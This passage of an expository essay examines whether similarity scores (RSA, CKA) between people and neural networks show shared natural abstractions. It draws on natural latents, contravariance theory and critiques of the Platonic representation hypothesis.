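Researchers can test whether a system uses a feature by changing that feature and seeing whether the system's answer changes. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann did this with a hard feature that explained little of the variance, and the network's answer about it reversed.

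Kondapaneni and colleagues developed a version for comparing networks, called a replacement test. They replace one concept's strengths in network A with those predicted from network B, leaving A's other concepts unchanged. They then rebuild A's activity and pass it to A's classifier. If B represents the concept the same way, A's answers should hardly change.

Replacing concepts that the second network predicted poorly changed the classifier's output more, but mainly when those concepts were important to its decisions. Replacing unimportant concepts had almost no effect, however badly they were predicted. The test can therefore show whether a mismatch affects decisions, which a low correlation alone can't do.

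Interventions can mislead as well. A network may have a backup for the altered feature, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the feature was irrelevant. A large change can also produce activity that no real image would cause. If the chosen direction mixes two features, as VGG-16's "animal" dimension mixes animals and cages, the result won't show which one mattered.

Because researchers can't edit a feature in someone's mind this precisely, they can edit the images instead. For example, removing the cages from the pictures of the parrot and the hamster should change the choice of a network that relies on the wire, but not the choice of people who rely on the animals.

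## Does agreement with people show a shared abstraction?

Crossed stimuli, stitching and interventions help researchers learn which features a system relies on. The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further, because it also says that many other minds would settle on the same features. To argue for it from a similarity score takes four steps:

1. A model's similarity matrix closely matches people's.
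2. So the model and people respond to the same features of the test items.
3. So they would respond to the same features of other items.
4. So the shared features are natural abstractions.

Uncertainty compounds across the three inferences. If each has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones are, the conclusion has a 73% chance. If the inference from the score to shared features has only a 60% chance and the other two stay at 90%, the conclusion's chance falls to 49%.

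### How far a score should change someone's mind

A high score is evidence for shared features only if different features would have been less likely to produce it. Suppose a researcher starts at even odds on whether a model and people share features, and shared features give a high score 90% of the time. Different features give a high score 60% of the time on confounded items but only 10% of the time on crossed ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of shared features after a high score is

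0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% on confounded items, and 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90% on crossed items.

These percentages are only illustrative, because the real rates are unknown. They show that the same score can be weak or strong evidence depending on the images used to compute it.

Collecting more high scores on confounded items adds evidence slowly. Each one multiplies the odds of a shared abstraction by 1.5, while a high score on crossed items multiplies them by 9, so it would take six independent high scores on confounded items to outweigh one on crossed items. Scores on confounded items are rarely independent, because most photograph collections contain the same correlations between shape, colour and texture.

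Ramirez (2026), in *Why “Convergent Evidence” and “Representational Similarity Analysis” Fail as Methodological Principles*, objects more generally to adding up results from different methods. RSA results that look alike can support incompatible conclusions about how neurons encode a stimulus, and a different but plausible assumption about noise can reverse the conclusion. Ramirez wants researchers to model explicitly how the neural code, the noise and the measurement produce the data. The source is a conference abstract without figures, so it is hard to judge how often such reversals happen.

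The same reasoning applies to low scores, but the conclusion depends heavily on how often shared features produce a high score. The table compares the original assumption of 90% with one of 60%. The last two columns give the probability of shared features after a high score and after a low score.

| Test items | Shared features score high | After a high score | After a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
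| Confounded | 90% of the time | 60% | 20% |
| Crossed | 90% of the time | 90% | 10% |
| Confounded | 60% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Crossed | 60% of the time | 86% | 31% |

If shared features score high 90% of the time, a low score is good evidence of different features. But stretching a unit or rotating a ring of units can lower a network's score even though it still does the same job, and in Braun and colleagues' linear networks the similarity matrix could be almost arbitrary. If shared features score high only 60% of the time, neither a high nor a low score on confounded items helps tell whether the features are the same. On crossed items, a high score is still strong evidence that they are, but a low score leaves nearly a one-in-three chance of it.

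### From the test items to other items

Two systems can respond to the same features in one set of images and to different features in another. For instance, VGG-16's "animal" dimension matched people's on many images but also responded to cages.

The inference would be safe if the match held on every possible image. Two systems whose Euclidean distances agree on all inputs have identical representations except for a rotation, reflection or shift. Any change to an image that moves one system's pattern then moves the other's by the same distance. A shape system and a texture system can't match on every image, because stimuli that cross shape with texture would produce different distances in the two. Second-order confounds arise because experiments use a small, unrepresentative sample of possible images.

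Dujmović and colleagues cite a study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that correlations reported in many earlier papers depended on the test dataset. A score that stays high on images chosen to break the old correlations is therefore much better evidence than one from more images of the same kind.

### The conditions for a natural latent

Even a feature that people and a model share on all images may not be a natural abstraction. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a formal account of what else it needs. In the paper's setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which could be two separate parts of a scene. Each agent explains the observations with a latent, a variable it infers rather than observes directly. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, but their latents may be completely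 different.

A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

The unknown bias of a die mediates between rolls, because the rolls are independent once we know the bias. But it isn't redundant over single rolls, since we can learn very little about it from one roll. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because we can see it in any small patch of the bicycle. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions when the observations are well-separated chunks of the gas. Every chunk has the same temperature, and once we know it, we can learn nothing about one chunk from the details of another.

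Exact natural latents are uncommon, so Wentworth and Lorell also allow approximate ones. For redundancy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing either observation, *H*(Λ | *X*ⱼ), must be below some small number ε. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have the same majority side about 98% of the time, so the majority side is approximately redundant over them.

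Their main theorem says that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation, if and only if her latent is natural. Any information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent. If each observation alone determines Alice's latent, that latent is shared information, so Bob's must determine it too. Conversely, Bob can use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observation alone determines it, which is the redundancy condition. If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

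Neither condition depends on the distances between items, so two networks can get a low similarity score despite sharing a natural latent, or a high score without sharing one. A network with one unit that distinguished cats from elephants had a CKA of only 0.11 with a network that also had a very active unit for day or dusk, though either network's activity could still identify the animal perfectly. Two networks that respond only to the brightness of the same corner pixel get a perfect score, but that brightness is not a natural latent because the rest of the picture doesn't determine it.

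Standard RSA and CKA studies don't test these conditions, because they record one pattern for each whole image. Testing redundancy would require showing parts of the images separately and checking whether the feature can be recovered from each part. Testing mediation would require taking images with the same value of the feature and checking whether one part still helps predict another.

The theorem's assumptions also need separate support. A high similarity score doesn't establish that a person and a model make the same predictions, or that they divide the world into the same observations. VGG-16 only labels images and doesn't predict them, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

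Wentworth and Lorell argue that concepts converge in practice. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, that people can interpret much of the structure inside neural networks, and that researchers can graft and merge separately trained networks. They also cite the 2024 study behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, but that study relied on similarity scores. Using both their argument and similarity scores as evidence for natural abstractions therefore risks counting the same evidence twice.

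### Gaps in the theory

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 critique by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, points out that the theory concerns information, not how a system encodes it. Its example is a scrambling function that is easy to compute but cryptographically hard to reverse. The scrambled version contains all the information in the original, but nobody could use it in practice. So even if Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, working out that function may be too difficult in practice. People who hope that AI systems will share human concepts usually mean that translation will be fairly easy, which the theory doesn't guarantee.

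Another problem is that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, both left or both right. If the variables are the two positions, the side is redundant because either position reveals it. A physicist could instead describe the same system by the particles' centre of mass and the displacement between them. The side is then no longer redundant, because the displacement alone doesn't reveal it. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents can agree on how to divide up the observations.

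Redundant information can also include features that most people wouldn't call natural. An observer can estimate both a gear's rotation speed and its temperature from any patch of the gear, so an arbitrary mixture, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature, is just as redundant. Erik and colleagues note that the mathematical definition covered all the redundant information at once, without identifying speed and temperature as separate abstractions. A similarity score has much the same limitation, since RSA with Euclidean distances doesn't change when a rotation mixes two units.

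Most importantly for the argument from similarity scores, Erik and colleagues found no theorem showing that learning systems tend to acquire natural abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell later supplied missing proofs about natural latents, including for approximate cases, but their theorem concerns what follows if an agent has such a latent. Whether people and neural networks have them is still an empirical question. Erik and colleagues review mixed evidence from networks. Separately trained image classifiers often develop similar circuits, but separately trained copies of BERT generalised differently, and networks that learned a simple algebraic task acquired different representations in different orders.

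In Erik and colleagues' account, different systems learn different subsets of a common stock of abstractions, so the hypothesis doesn't predict that every pair of minds will score high. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would learn it from very few examples. A low score between people and a model that has never seen colours is therefore compatible with the hypothesis. A better test would be how quickly the model learned colours once it could see them.

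### Is similarity what representation consists in?

Some philosophers would deny that we need evidence about features. Paul Churchland argued in the late 1980s that the brain represents things as positions in a space of neural activity, so that comparing two people's concepts means comparing positions. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that positions can be compared only within the same space, and that no two brains have the same neurons or history.

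According to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, Churchland thought Laakso and Cottrell had solved this problem by finding that networks with different input codes and numbers of hidden units arranged items in similar ways. Churchland concluded that people don't need identical concepts to understand each other, only concepts that relate to one another in similar ways.

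Fodor and Lepore replied that the difficulty was how to weight features, not how to compare spaces of different sizes. If one person's concept of a dog includes loyalty and another's doesn't, the similarity of the two concepts depends on how much loyalty matters to the first person's concept. This can vary with the concept and the occasion. A similarity formula has to fix these weights, but Fodor and Lepore saw no principled way to choose them. CKA gives more weight to features that vary more in the system's activity, which is convenient but isn't based on a theory of meaning.

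Churchland's view has become more attractive since then because language models learn so much from relations between words. Dujmović and colleagues cite Piantadosi and Hill, who argue that these models capture important aspects of meaning if meaning comes from relations between internal states. If meaning does come from these relations, a close match in similarity structure across a very wide range of items would be direct evidence of shared meaning.

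But this defence supports only the inference from similar matrices to similar representations. A natural latent depends on the outside world, because separate parts of the environment must each determine it. Two systems could therefore have the same representations in Churchland's sense without having a natural latent. To show that they have one, a defender of Churchland's view would still have to find out what in the world the systems' internal states track.

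### When a hard task leaves few solutions

Another reply is that few different sets of features can solve a hard task. *Contravariance Theory* formalizes this idea mathematically and presents two main results.

The first concerns two networks whose activity differs only by an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) at each of two neighbouring layers. Most units in these networks pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0, so their responses bend at zero. An affine map can stretch and mix activity, but it can't remove a bend. If affine maps relate the networks both before and after this step, the bends must line up, which forces individual units to match.

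The guarantee covers only units that the task uses, meaning units that receive both positive and negative inputs during the task and affect the next layer. If a layer of *d* units needs at least *m* used units to support a given level of performance, then at least *m*/*d* of the units in one network have a counterpart in the other. For example, if a task requires 400 of a layer's 512 units, at least 78% of the 512 have a counterpart.

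The second result works backwards from a match at a late layer to the earlier layers, and it requires more than the first. The table compares its requirements with what researchers know about people and models.

| Requirement | People and models |
|---|---|
| An affine map relates the late layers on every input in the task | Similarity scores come from a sample of inputs and are often moderate |
| No layer has units that duplicate the work of others | Untested in brains and in most networks |
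| The layers correspond, or at least their units can be matched step by step | Unclear for a brain and a network |
| The weights avoid a rare set of exceptions | Unknown, because training might favour the exceptions |

Randomly chosen weights would avoid the exceptions with certainty, but training doesn't choose weights at random. *Contravariance Theory* identifies the main assumptions still to check as that trained weights also avoid the exceptions and that networks have no spare units. It argues that real networks may use a large share of their units, since larger language models keep improving when they also get more data and computing power. That is reasonable indirect evidence, but a network can use most of its units and still contain some duplicates.

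Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If *e* is the error at the late layer and *L* limits how much the error can grow at each step back, the share of units in an earlier layer that match with accuracy θ is at least

1 − *e*² × (product of *L*² over the steps) / ( (1 − θ)² *d* ).

This guarantee can weaken quickly. Suppose the layer has 512 units and is five steps back, and *L* is 2. To guarantee that 90% of its units match with an accuracy of 0.9, the error at the late layer must be no more than about 0.022. The paper doesn't calculate *L* for real networks, so we don't yet know how much of the agreement in practice this bound would explain.

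Some experiments do fit the theory. When researchers trained recurrent networks on harder tasks, the networks' activity became more similar across runs, even though their weights became less similar. For two image classifiers trained from different starting points, a linear map related the two closely before each nonlinear step and less closely after it, and the match recovered at the next layer.

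Contravariance is a good reason to expect similar features in two networks that perform the same demanding task. It is a weaker reason to expect them in a person and an image classifier, because labelling photographs is only a small part of what human vision does. If the task includes no cats with elephant skin, the theorems also don't predict how either system would respond to one. Even two networks that match perfectly, unit by unit, could both rely on a shortcut such as a planted pixel, and their match would not make that pixel a natural abstraction.

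*Contravariance Theory* recommends that neuroscientists use complex natural tasks, because simple ones allow too many solutions. This is compatible with using crossed stimuli, since a researcher can train models on a hard natural task and then use crossed images to find out which solution they learned.

### Do large models converge?

Huh and colleagues made a broader argument for shared abstractions in 2024. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Unlike contravariance, which concerns systems that solve the same task, this hypothesis also covers systems that learn different tasks in the same world. The main evidence was that better language models more closely matched vision models in which items they represented as similar.

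Similarity between a vision model and a language model is stronger evidence of a shared abstraction than similarity between two image classifiers, because a language model that reads only captions can't use a planted pixel or the texture of a background. But captions can also mention features such as fur, so the similarity could come from those features rather than from the concept of a cat. It may also mostly reflect broad topics.

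The measured agreement was also partly an artefact. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two ways larger models get higher scores by chance. Layers with more units have a higher CKA even when their activity is unrelated. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best-matching pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

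Their correction repeats the whole analysis many times with the images and captions shuffled, so that the pairing is random. Let *t* be a threshold that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

(score − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. A raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.40.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This measure finds the 10 items most similar to each item in each model and counts how many the two lists share. Chance agreement is about 1%, however many units the models have. Gröger and colleagues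 concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this comparison mixed up two differences between the measures. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers all the items and uses distances. To separate the two differences, the paper added a measure that covers all the items but ignores exact distances. It links the items into a minimum spanning tree, the single network with the shortest possible total length, and counts how many links two models share. This measure also rose with model size after correction, and its correlation with the nearest-neighbour measure was 0.97.

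You et al. then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about the distance between the items. At a moderate setting, where a 10% disagreement cut the weight to about 0.39, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global one 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both kept only about 6%. Some decline was inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, but the advantage of larger models also shrank as the setting became stricter. Models therefore seem to converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

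Shi and colleagues dispute both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and in their data about 88% of the links that two models shared were of this kind. The supposedly global measure therefore mostly repeated the local one. They also showed that the correction can create a misleading trend when applied to the best-matching pair of layers. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance and prepared the data as the original study did, the trend kept its direction after the correction. So it is still open whether models converge on overall distances.

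Even agreement about neighbours depends on the number of items. Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that it collapsed on much larger sets when they still compared only the 10 nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale, because the 10 nearest among a million items are far closer than the 10 nearest among a thousand. Agreement stayed nearly stable in several of their tests when they increased the number of neighbours with the size of the set.

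Shuffling can't detect a confound, which is the more serious limitation for the argument about people and models. The shape and texture systems had a CKA of 0.81 on pictures in which the two features matched 95% of the time. With 1,000 such pictures, shuffling would lower the CKA to about 0.001 on average, so the corrected score is still about 0.81. The correction shows that the two systems' responses are related, but a confound can cause that relationship. Switching to nearest neighbours doesn't help, because features that produce the same distances also produce the same neighbours.

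### One category, different cues

The redundancy condition suggests a different defence of high scores. If a natural abstraction can be recovered from several parts of the world, different systems may recover it from different parts. Two observers can measure a gear's speed from different patches of the gear, and in the same way one system might recognise a cat by its outline and another by its fur. A high score between these systems would not mean that they use the same features, but it could still reflect real agreement about the category.

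Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics supports this defence, up to a point. If outline and fur each determine the kind of animal, and are independent once the kind is known, then the kind is a natural latent. Real photographs nearly meet the first condition, redundancy. Suppose half the pictures are of cats. If shape and texture match in 95% of the pictures, knowing the texture reduces the uncertainty about shape from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. If they match in 99%, 0.08 bits remain. On crossed pictures the full bit remains, because the texture no longer gives any information about the shape.

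But this would also count detecting planted pixels as knowledge of animals. As long as every picture contains its pixel, the pixel's position determines the category as reliably as the animal does. In the proof of the theorem, Bob can use a single observation as his latent, as a network that looks only at the pixel does. Alice's category is still a function of Bob's latent, but only because every picture has a pixel that marks its category. People who say that two minds share the concept of a cat usually mean more than this kind of dependence.

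Removing a cue can help distinguish a system that has learned a category from one that has learned only the cue. A system that has the category and can recognize it from several cues should still represent it when one is missing, while a system that relies on the missing cue alone should fail. The table shows what to expect when researchers remove the fur or the outline from pictures of animals.

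| System relies on | Both cues present | Outline only | Fur only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | Recognises the animal | Recognises it | Fails |
| Fur | Recognises the animal | Fails | Recognises it |
| Either cue | Recognises the animal | Recognises it | Recognises it |
| Both cues together | Recognises the animal | Fails | Fails |

The first three systems might all score similarly on ordinary photographs, but only the third meets the redundancy condition through its own abilities and not just because the cues occur together in the pictures. The networks that Dujmović and colleagues trained on pixels clearly failed this test, so the redundancy defence doesn't apply to their high similarity scores with visual cortex.

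A single failure after a cue is removed is hard to interpret, because the system may rely mainly on that cue and still understand something about the category, or it may fail only because the altered picture is unfamiliar. Success is also ambiguous, since the system might switch from fur to colour, which could be another shortcut. Confidence that the system has learned the abstraction should grow with the number and variety of cues that researchers can remove without making it fail. They should also check the system's internal pattern as well as its answer, because a classifier may output "cat" for an outline even when its internal pattern is far from the one for ordinary cats.

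Passing these tests would not show that the mediation condition holds. Long-haired cats look bulkier than short-haired ones, so an animal's outline gives some information about its fur even when we know it is a cat. "Cat" is therefore at best an approximate natural latent for these two cues. To establish even that, researchers would have to measure how much the outline reveals about the fur among animals that people and the model both treat as cats.
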